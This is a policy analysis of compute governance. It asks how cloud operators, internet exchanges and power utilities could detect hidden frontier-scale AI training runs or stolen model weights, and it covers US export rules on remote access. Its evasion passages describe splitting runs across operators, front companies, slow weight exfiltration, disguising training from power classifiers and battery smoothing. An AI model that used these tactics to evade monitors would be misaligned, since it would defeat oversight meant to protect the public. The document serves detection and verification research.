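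The trading company may also be a reseller that plans to rent the machines to others, in which case checking the company reveals very little about the users. The operator's contract can require the reseller to check its own customers and pass on their names. Many operators have no such clause, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need.

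The next piece of evidence is the customer's stated use, which covers what it will run, for whom, and with how much compute. This statement proves nothing by itself, but the operator can test it. For example, a company that says it is adapting small models for shipping firms will struggle to explain why it has run one job on 8,000 chips for three months.

Finally, the operator has to repeat the check, because companies change hands and customers change what they do. It could do so once a year and whenever the owner, source of payment or scale of use changes.

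A careful front company could pass all of this with genuine documents, just as smugglers can have genuine import papers. The check still makes the deception harder and gives investigators names to pursue. It also commits the customer to a story the operator can compare with its own records.

### What the records reveal

Operators usually bill by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour. The bill shows how many accelerators a customer had and for how long, and Egan and Heim point out that an operator can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. Hardware measurements also show how heavily the customer used the chips, how much power the chips drew and how much data they exchanged over the interconnect, the fast internal network that joins the accelerators in a cluster. The operator can collect all of this without reading the customer's files.

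Different kinds of work produce different patterns of activity. Pre-training usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady level for weeks. The chips exchange updates over the interconnect in regular bursts, little traffic leaves the cluster, and the job periodically saves a copy of the model to storage. Inference for the public tends to run on many small groups of chips that work mostly independently. Its load varies with the time of day, and requests arrive constantly from outside. Rendering a film can occupy as many chips as pre-training but hardly uses the interconnect.

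The rating of "likely feasible" for this kind of classification is an engineering judgement, not a measured error rate, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems. The growth of reinforcement learning has made classification harder. In this later stage of training, a model learns from the results of many attempts at tasks. Much of the compute goes into producing those attempts, so an operator who sees only the hardware could mistake the job for inference.

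Even a fairly accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because most large customers are honest. Suppose 10 of an operator's 1,000 large customers are hiding a training run. A classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 59 customers, about 50 of them wrongly. A flag therefore justifies asking the customer questions, but is weak grounds for suspending its account.

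The amount of compute a customer uses is more reliable evidence than the type of work it appears to be running. A customer can disguise training by adding meaningless traffic or interrupting the job, but it still pays for every chip-hour, and the disguise adds to the bill. The operator can therefore calculate an upper limit on how much the customer could have computed, however the work was disguised.

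Some operators rent out whole machines without installing any of their own software on them. They still have billing records, power readings and data on the traffic through their network switches, but they may not know how heavily the chips are used. A neocloud that uses Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would also have chip utilization data.

Confidential computing might eventually establish what these records cannot, such as whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. It keeps a customer's code and data encrypted even while the chip is using them, so the operator cannot read them. Attestation shows which software ran. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, customers could use confidential computing to prove such details without revealing anything else.

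### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Executive Order 14110 set its general reporting threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit numbers, and that the training run achieves 40 per cent of this on average. Then:

- chip-seconds = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹
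- chip-hours = 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million
- chips needed for a 90-day run = 69 million ÷ (90 × 24) ≈ 32,000

An operator could work out from a bill for 69 million chip-hours that the customer performed at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the total at full speed. If the customer claimed to have achieved only 30 per cent of full speed, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold, but at 50 per cent it would be 1.25 × 10²⁶, above it. The number format also matters, since an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Close to a threshold, the operator therefore needs measurements from the hardware as well as the bill. Further away, the bill is enough, because a customer with a million chip-hours could not have come near 10²⁶ at any level of efficiency.

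Now suppose the developer rents 8,000 chips from each of four operators, under four company names. Each operator bills for about 17 million chip-hours, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, which is a quarter of the threshold. No operator sees the other three bills, so none can work out the total or discover that the four customers have the same owner. If the four sites exchange updates, each operator sees encrypted traffic going to outside addresses but might mistake it for a backup.

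The developer needs no special technique if it has time. It can train on 8,000 chips at the first operator for 90 days, then copy the unfinished model to the second and continue there. A model with a trillion weights might take up 16 terabytes, including everything needed to resume training, and an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could move that in about four hours. The whole run would take a year instead of three months. If each operator could supply 32,000 chips, the developer could spend about 22 days with each and lose almost no time.

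Using all four sites at once is harder. In the usual method, every chip has to receive the combined updates from all the others before the next step can start. For a model with a trillion weights, the updates might come to 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. If each step takes 20 seconds of computation, training would take about nine times as long. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same link would add less than 2 per cent to the training time. The researchers tested DiLoCo on models far smaller than a frontier model, so four clusters of 8,000 chips might not learn as well as one of 32,000.

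A regulator should therefore assume that splitting a run in sequence is practical and that splitting it in parallel is at least possible. One response is to lower the reporting threshold. At 10²⁵ operations, each of the four operators would have to report, and a developer would need more than ten operators to stay below the threshold everywhere, but the rule would also cover more honest customers. Heim and colleagues prefer standard reports from every operator, which someone could then add up, though this requires a reliable way to match customers across operators.

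### The rules on remote access

The US government first tried to create a general duty to identify cloud customers. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US cloud operators verify the identity and owners of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers' training of certain large models. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later. This removed the legal basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. The government has since relied on export controls.

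From October 2023, export controls required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to a third country, but it was unclear whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on companies that supply cloud operators with chips used to train models for Chinese firms. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS called this a red flag for military-intelligence or weapons uses, which is a warning to investigate rather than a ban. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them, and Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers.

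In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China and attached conditions on remote access. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications case by case for chips such as the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The recipient must have KYC procedures that keep out unauthorised remote users, and the rule also requires a list of certain remote users. The list is useful evidence, but it comes from the recipient, which may be a Chinese cloud operator, and BIS would find it hard to check.

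The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), would bring remote access under the export control statute. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same month, mainly concerns chip sales. It would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales, and would let trusted US companies place chips in their own data centres abroad without a licence. The main remaining safeguard at those data centres would be the company's own checks on its renters. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless members pass them first, perhaps as part of a larger bill.

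BIS's interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of compute to restricted companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

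The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it, as would 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The limit applies to capacity rather than total operations, so the length of the rental doesn't matter. In the example above, each rental of 8,000 H100s would have about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the limit. A restricted company that wanted 32,000 H100s would have to divide its order among at least 43 data centres.

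Those data centres would also have to be separate. The rule adds up capacity across linked sites, including those that share resources or balance workloads digitally, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A training run that spans several operators might link their sites in this sense, possibly without any of the operators knowing.

The rule makes the chip supplier responsible for gathering much of the evidence. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This incentive is stronger than those in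 the Chip Security Act, because a supplier that avoids asking questions puts itself at risk.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the data centre also needs a licence if it later uses chips it already has to provide restricted access. Existing arrangements above the limit must be licensed within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that it is unclear which arrangements qualify. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the use of remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. It could therefore apply to a cloud operator whose customer is a Singaporean developer with a Chinese client.

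Two gaps remain. The rule does not apply to chips in US data centres, because they have not left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent compute in Virginia. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, though companies must report their use of the exemption to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). An operator would have difficulty confirming from hardware records that a cluster was training only recommender systems, so it would mostly have to rely on the customer's word.

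The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute. Yet BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered rentals in which a restricted company is the main user of the data centre. The duty on chip suppliers is probably easier to defend than the duty on foreign operators, because BIS has long restricted exports according to their end use, while an operator that takes on a new customer ships nothing.

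Nvidia's contracts reportedly also limit the service that cloud operators may sell to Chinese firms. A contract avoids the question of BIS's authority, but only Nvidia can enforce it, and Nvidia's main sanction is again to withhold future chips.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Egan and Heim are too optimistic when they say that their approach requires no trade-off with privacy because operators already have the usage data. A customer who gives an operator data for billing has not agreed to share it with the government. The size and timing of a training run can also reveal a company's plans, and some of the largest operators develop AI models themselves. As Heim and colleagues suggest, a high threshold and limits on what data leaves the operator would reduce the problem.

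The November rule creates a different privacy problem, because it sends information about a data centre's customers to its chip supplier. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, so a neocloud may have to tell a competitor about its customers. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and give the supplier only the result, if BIS accepted that as sufficient information.

The relative cost of the checks depends heavily on the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day rental of 8,000 chips would cost about $35 million, and a thorough check costing $50,000 would add 0.14 per cent. For a rental just above the BIS limit, 758 H100s for the same period, it would add about 1.5 per cent. Neither increase is likely to stop a sale, but a small operator would also need staff who understand a 132-page rule. For companies that built data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese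 demand, losing those customers would matter far more than the paperwork.

Critics of cloud rules have long warned that customers would move to operators in other countries. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access, partly because US operators would lose business while China built up its own capacity. The November rule reduces the risk of customers moving because it applies to US-controlled chips anywhere in the world, whatever the nationality of the company that rents them out. A Chinese developer gains nothing by switching from an American operator in Malaysia to a Malaysian one. It could still use Chinese chips, hide behind a front company or rent from a data centre in the United States. American authorities could monitor the last option most easily if a rule required US operators to check their customers' identities.

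## Obtaining evidence from network operators and internet exchanges

A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud operator to report on it, but it still needs other companies to connect the site to the internet. Those companies might notice a stolen model being sent out of the site, or two distant clusters constantly exchanging data. Most of the useful evidence is found outside internet exchanges, even though hundreds of networks can meet at a single exchange. No exchange appears to take part in compute governance so far.

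### How an exchange works

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which belong to access providers, cloud companies, universities and others. Ernicke's *Knotenpunkt des Internets* describes three ways for one network to reach another. It can pay a transit provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, it can run a private link to the other network, or both networks can connect to an internet exchange.

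At an exchange, each member connects its router to a port on a shared local network. Members agree among themselves what traffic to swap, and the exchange passes it between their ports. Each port has a fixed maximum speed. The fastest at DE-CIX in Frankfurt, one of the world's largest exchanges, runs at 800 gigabits per second. Internet Society's *DE-CIX Frankfurt* lists 999 member networks in April 2026, with a combined port capacity of 106 terabits per second (Tbit/s). Traffic reached a record 22.30 Tbit/s on 10 November, as players downloaded a new video game, according to Telecompaper's *DE-CIX sees record internet traffic with GTA VI pre-downloads* (2026).

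Internet exchange operators know who their members are and how much traffic crosses each port. Many exchanges publish their total volume, usually every five minutes, because a busy exchange attracts new members. In *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2025) collected these figures from 472 exchanges, whose combined daily peak was about 300 Tbit/s in late 2024. They found no public figures from China. Totals are useful for spotting a cable failure or a popular football match, but they contain no information about individual customers.

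For more detail, an exchange can sample packets, the small units in which networks send data. Each packet has a header with its source and destination addresses. The exchange in *Watching the IPv6 Takeoff from an IXP's Viewpoint* (2014) recorded the first 128 bytes of one packet in 16,000, because storing everything was virtually impossible. Such samples can still show which networks exchange traffic. *A new intrinsic way to measure IXP performance* (2015) reports that an earlier study by Ager and colleagues used them to find around 50,000 new links at one exchange. In the 2014 study, the addresses were scrambled before storage to protect privacy, so an investigator could not trace a customer from such records.

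### What bypasses the exchange

Private links are the largest gap in the evidence from exchanges. *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (2016) examined the links between other networks and access providers that served about half of US broadband subscribers, and all of those links were private. A cloud company that connects two of its own sites over its own fibre also has no reason to send the traffic through an exchange. Traffic between accelerators in one cluster never leaves the building. Encryption normally hides the content of traffic that does cross an exchange.

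A transit provider sees more of a given customer. It has a contract with that customer, knows where the connection ends, and can keep flow records, which summarise how much data went from one address to another and when. The data centre's own network team sees the most, because it can trace traffic to a particular machine and may even be able to read it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that, in a common arrangement, a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts data, which then travels unencrypted inside.

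| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Internet exchange | Traffic on each member's port; a small sample of packet headers | Private links, transit and traffic inside a data centre |
| Transit provider | The customer's identity; the addresses, times and volumes of the traffic it carries | Traffic that the customer sends by another route; encrypted content |
| Data centre's network team | Which machine sent the data; internal traffic; sometimes the content | What happens to the data after it reaches the next network |

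Because the network team works for the company under scrutiny or for its landlord, an outside body that wants independent evidence would start with the transit provider.

### A stolen model

The weights of a large model might take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy them over a 10 Gbit/s connection in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If traffic at the Frankfurt exchange were at its record level, the transfer would add 0.045 per cent to it for about three five-minute readings. Nobody would notice this on the exchange's traffic graph, and companies make legitimate transfers of the same size when they back up data or publish open models.

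The theft would be far more obvious on the server that sent the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot's reply uses about 200 bytes per token, and they assume a busy accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second. A server with eight accelerators would then send about 26 megabits per second (Mbit/s), so a transfer at 10 Gbit/s would be nearly 400 times its normal output. A network team with an alarm for unusual outgoing traffic would catch it, though perhaps only after the transfer had finished.

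A patient thief can avoid the spike by sending the same terabyte over 30 days. This needs only 3.1 Mbit/s, which would raise that server's output by about 12 per cent. An alarm based on volume alone would probably miss it, but the team could still catch it by limiting which outside addresses a server may contact.

Outside records are more useful once someone suspects a theft. If the victim can say roughly when the data left and from which address, the transit provider can look up where it went. An exchange might also help if the transfer crossed it and the exchange still has its traffic samples with the addresses intact. A terabyte sent in full-sized packets of 1,500 bytes takes about 670 million packets, so sampling one in 16,000 would record about 40,000 of them, however slowly the data was sent.

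### Training across several sites

In the earlier example of a developer with four clusters, each site would send 2 terabytes of updates after every 20-second step of ordinary training. That is 800 Gbit/s, enough to fill the fastest port at DE-CIX, so the developer would almost certainly lease private fibre instead. If the sites use DiLoCo and combine their results only every 500 steps, the average falls to 1.6 Gbit/s, or 0.007 per cent of the traffic record at DE-CIX Frankfurt.

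The original DiLoCo method leaves a recognisable pattern because the sites send all their updates in one large burst. Later versions spread the traffic over time. The method in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) sends part of the model at a time while computation continues, and compresses the updates to four bits per number. It trained models about as well as the ordinary method with 400 times less bandwidth. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), simulations of training across two and eight data centres also needed far less bandwidth than ordinary training. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), methods of this kind still work when only some of the sites combine their results at a given moment, so the sites do not have to follow a common schedule.

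Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who hides from regulators by splitting training across small sites. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s and a 100 Mbit/s internet connection, which is slower than the average American household's download speed. In the simulation, 34 such sites with about $31 million of hardware could reach 10²⁵ operations within two years. Even if every site constantly used its full connection, their combined traffic would be 3.4 Gbit/s.

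Rahman concludes that monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to catch such a developer, who could add random pauses or route the data through relays. Rahman bases this on the small volumes of data involved and did not test a detector on recorded traffic. The simulation also extrapolates a long way, since the largest published run with these methods used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ operations. The hidden run would be inefficient, producing a model only as good as one from an efficient run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations at a single site. These details matter little to the conclusion about traffic, because the amounts of data are tiny compared with what networks carry every day. Rahman expects more from chip tracking, whistleblowers and limits on unregistered hardware.

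Network operators may have better evidence in their contracts. If two large data centres with apparently unrelated owners share a leased fibre line, the company that leased it out knows this without inspecting any traffic. The shared line could matter under the BIS rule of November 2026, which adds up the capacity of linked sites. Lease records would not expose Rahman's 34 small sites, which need only ordinary internet connections, but they might expose the few large clusters that a developer in a hurry would prefer.

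### Timing servers at exchanges

Exchanges are more promising for location verification, which needs their buildings and connections rather than their records. A landmark server at an exchange could connect directly to many local networks, avoiding some of the detours that delay a chip's reply. Chips on networks that do not connect there would still reply by longer routes, which could cause false alarms.

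An exchange could also be a more acceptable host for a landmark than a cloud company. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google, and a neocloud might not want its chips to report to a competitor's machines. DE-CIX is independent of the data centres and carriers it connects, but it occupies several buildings in Frankfurt, so the verifier would need to know which one held the landmark.

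Exchanges would provide uneven coverage. Kirci and colleagues count 15 in Jakarta and 11 in Singapore, close to smuggling routes, but about half of all countries have only one and 50 have none. In countries without an exchange, landmarks would have to go in ordinary data centres. No exchange appears to have hosted a trial yet, although one would need little more than a server, a port and some chips whose location is already known.

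### Taps on a data centre's links

Several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI would monitor traffic at the data centre itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the parties jointly monitor what goes in and out, to reduce the risk of someone moving model weights improperly, but does not work out how they would do this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider tamper-evident taps inside the data centre, which would record random samples of data going to and from the accelerators. They think tapping individual chips would be very difficult. Taps on whole servers would be easier to install but reveal less.

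In the more detailed design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device on every link between the cluster and the outside world computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the data centre keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the data centre must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the inspector. If the data centre has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this.

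The design uses optical splitters, passive parts that copy the light in a fibre, to stop either side from cheating. They let the data centre's operator confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. But the taps work only if they cover every connection out of the building, so someone must also guard against hidden cables and radio links. Even then, a developer could run undeclared work and keep the results inside.

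Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 Mbit/s. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically runs at 100 Gbit/s, more than 2,500 times faster. They point to existing equipment that does parts of the job at full speed, and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### What networks already do together

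Network operators have long cooperated on a different problem, routing security. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach, but BGP has no built-in way to check these claims. A network can therefore announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive their traffic. In 2014 a group of operators began Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary scheme whose members promise to check their customers' announcements, register their own and keep their contact details current. Internet exchanges have their own version, which includes filtering false announcements and helping operators coordinate.

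Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MANRS grew from 13 network operators to more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, though growth has recently flattened. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that over 83 per cent of member networks met the filtering requirement and over 95 per cent met the registration requirement. Members were also more likely than other networks to follow the recommended practices. Internet Society's *Recap* (2025) reports a 53 per cent fall in routing incidents over two years, based on the scheme's own figures, but these do not establish that MANRS caused the fall.

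Compliance is weaker where MANRS only recommends an action. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified 6,922 networks that carried packets in 2023 with addresses that should never appear on the public internet, and 359 of them belonged to MANRS. Du and colleagues note that there was no rigorous enforcement and that the organisers raised members' failures with them only in private.

The contact details may be the most useful product of this cooperation for compute governance, since a clearinghouse that traces an attack to a network needs to reach someone there quickly. The norms would be harder to copy. Anyone can use public routing data to check whether a network filters false routes, but outsiders have no similar way to check whether it reports suspicious customers. Operators also benefit directly from secure routing, but they may lose business if they report a customer.

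In July 2025, attackers hijacked a route by combining a technical attack with deception and exploiting a network provider's weak checks on new customers, according to LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. LACNIC worked on the case with the registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The case suggests that network operators and compute regulators share an interest in better identity checks, which would protect routing and make it harder for a front company to obtain a connection.

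### DE-CIX and the intelligence service

When a government wants the traffic itself, an exchange may challenge it in court. In 2008 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, asked to tap DE-CIX's exchange in Frankfurt. DE-CIX later told a parliamentary inquiry that the BND was exceeding a legal limit of one fifth of the exchange's capacity, according to Fortune (2016). DE-CIX sued the government in September 2016, saying it had an obligation to its customers to try to keep surveillance within the law.

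DE-CIX objected that the BND copied whole fibres with optical splitters and could not reliably remove communications between Germans. The BND said it filtered out these communications, but nobody had independently verified the filter, and earlier versions were only 95 per cent effective, according to Data Center Dynamics.

In May 2018 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed DE-CIX's suit. Daily Sabah (2018) reports that the court also said the government could compel DE-CIX to help with the surveillance. That October, DE-CIX took its objections about domestic traffic to the Constitutional Court. It had also begun a second suit in March, against orders to intercept communications between foreigners.

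The Constitutional Court ruled on that kind of surveillance in May 2020. It held that the government was wrong to deny foreigners abroad constitutional privacy protection, according to Fortune (2020), and gave it until the end of 2021 to change the law. DE-CIX said the ruling settled most of its objections in keeping with the aims of its lawsuit, according to Capacity's *DE-CIX ‘vindicated’ by German court’s anti-spying decision*.

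Asking DE-CIX to copy traffic in search of hidden training runs would invite the same dispute, and if Rahman is right, the evidence would probably be useless. Hosting a timing server would not expose DE-CIX members' communications. Requesting the records of one suspected theft would be less intrusive than copying traffic but more intrusive than hosting a timing server, since even packet headers reveal who communicated with whom.

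## Obtaining evidence from power utilities

Electricity use is harder to hide than network traffic. A developer can spread its data transfers over weeks, but a large cluster needs megawatts for as long as it runs. The power supplier can easily measure how much a site uses, but it is much harder for it to work out what the machines are doing.

### What a utility holds

A utility's records on a large customer begin with a connection request, often filed years before the first chip arrives. The request gives the site's address, the applicant's legal name, the amount of power wanted and the date it is needed, usually with a schedule of how demand will grow. Engineers need these details to work out whether the lines and transformers can carry the load. The applicant may be a property company with no tenant yet, and developers often apply in several places for one project, so a request is weak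 evidence that anyone will build at the site.

If the project goes ahead, the utility and the customer agree on a contracted capacity, which is the most power the site may draw. After that, the evidence comes from measurements, typically taken at the intervals below.

| Record | How often | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Once, before construction | Planned size, address and applicant |
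| Contracted capacity | When the contract changes | The most the site can take from the grid |
| Billing meter | Every 15 minutes to an hour | Whether the site is running, and on what scale |
| Grid operator's control system | Every few seconds | Sudden starts and stops |
| Phasor measurement unit, a fast meter used to watch the grid's stability | 30 to 60 times a second | Swings within a second, which may include the rhythm of training |

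Phasor units usually sit at substations, where they may measure several customers together, so a regulator that wants fast measurements of one data centre may have to pay for a new meter.

A utility's monthly bills are enough to distinguish a warehouse of working servers from one full of empty shells, provided that the owner claims the machines are running. A warehouse with 1,250 working servers of eight accelerators each would draw about 14 MW, while one full of empty shells, as in the Super Micro case, would draw little power beyond what its lights use.

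### A 45 MW customer

The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, worked out earlier from cloud bills, needs about 32,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server's other parts, the network and the cooling brings the total to roughly 1.4 kW. Then:

- power = 32,000 × 1.4 kW = 44,800 kW, or about 45 MW
- energy over 90 days = 44.8 MW × 2,160 hours ≈ 97,000 MWh

Newer chips draw more power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of Nvidia GB200s whose planners allowed 960 watts for each GPU alone and later judged this conservative. But each of these chips also does more work, so a developer would need fewer of them.

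An average American home uses about 1.2 kW, so the 45 MW cluster draws as much power as about 37,000 homes. Some industrial customers draw as much or more. A steel mill that melts a million tonnes of scrap a year, at 400 kWh a tonne, averages 46 MW. An aluminium smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year, at 14 MWh a tonne, averages 400 MW. A utility that serves heavy industry would therefore not be alarmed by a 45 MW customer, but it should be surprised if the address is supposed to be a warehouse.

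As sites get smaller, their power use soon becomes hard to distinguish from that of ordinary businesses. If the developer splits its run among four sites, each draws about 11 MW. The 758 H100s needed to exceed the BIS limit on remote access draw a little over 1 MW, about as much as a small factory. Rahman's hidden sites, equivalent to 16 H100s each, would use about 22 kW, less than 20 homes use.

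### Training and serving as electrical loads

In ordinary training, a cluster's power rises and falls in a regular cycle because all the chips stop computing at the same time to exchange updates. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the rate at about one cycle a second and assume that power falls by about 30 per cent in each pause. In a 45 MW cluster, that would be a swing of more than 10 MW about once a second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power of an individual H100 chip can fall much more steeply, by 80 per cent almost instantly, when it stops computing to communicate.

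When machines serve a model to users, their power use doesn't rise and fall together as it does in training, partly because the time an answer will take isn't known until it is finished. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 per cent of power capacity as a safe margin, because the machines peaked together, while inference left about 21 per cent.

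Hourly readings from a billing meter can at best raise a suspicion that a data center is training a model. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training resembles a large, steady industrial load in hourly data. Serving a model to users often produces a daily cycle, but a busy service with customers on several continents can look just as steady.

### Tests of workload detection

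The best measured results come from probes inside the server. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before.

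They also tried four ways to disguise training as inference. The hardest to detect alternated ordinary inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, and the improved classifier caught only 48 to 88 per cent of these, depending on the model. Updating the weights causes a short, deep dip in power, and adding a rule to flag this dip raised detection to at least 98 per cent. All four disguises cut the speed of training, by 28 to 69 per cent.

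Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took on the easier task of checking whether a chip's current looks like the work its operator has declared. The method needs recordings of permitted work but no examples of cheating. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds.

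The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. If the same rate held for each of 32,000 chips, the verifier would face about 87,000 false alarms a day and would have to watch only a sample of the chips. The reference recordings are also a weak point, because the verifier makes them on the operator's own hardware. An operator that secretly trained during 18 of the 358 windows used to set the alarm level could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

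Utilities have no probes inside servers. The study closest to their situation, by Kimpson and colleagues, looks for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole site. The timing of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the study uses a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Billing meters and most control systems are too slow, but a phasor measurement unit is fast enough.

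A 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about three alarms a day at an honest site. A second test, which combines evidence from many windows, raised three false alarms in a day across 2,000 simulated honest sites. The strongest disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, went undetected by that test in 13 per cent of day-long runs. But in a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 per cent more compute.

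All these site-level results come from simulated power data. The model of training relies on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and did not check it against real recordings. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also draws power in a regular pattern. For now, the method is worth trying at a willing data centre but is too uncertain to support an accusation.

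Estimating how much computation took place is even harder. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's entire capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This figure falls to about 6 per cent if the verifier has much more information and can, for example, rerun the declared work under the same conditions. A utility could not do that, so its energy readings are a poor substitute for a cloud operator's record of chip-hours.

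### What hides the pattern

On-site generation weakens utility evidence the most, because it can hide a site's size as well as its activity. The utility's meter records only the power the site takes from the grid. If a 45 MW cluster gets 35 MW from its own gas turbines, it looks like a 10 MW customer, and a site that generates all its own power may not be a customer at all. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used gas turbines at its Memphis data centre while it waited for a larger grid connection. For such a site, an investigator would need the gas supplier's records or the turbines' air-pollution permit.

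Batteries can remove the rhythm of training from a building's power draw while leaving its monthly electricity use almost unchanged. The racks in *EasyRider* combine batteries with filters, so a power swing lasting milliseconds reaches the grid as a gradual change over 30 seconds or more. A meter outside the building would then not detect the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the battery must charge and discharge in time with the training, so a meter on the battery would still reveal the training, if the verifier could get one installed there.

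Software can do something similar. The operators of the 100 MW-scale cluster fill the pauses with extra work only to keep power use steady, and a user can turn this on with a single setting. In simulation, the site-level detector still found training when the operator filled the pauses, but nobody has tested it against a system like this cluster's.

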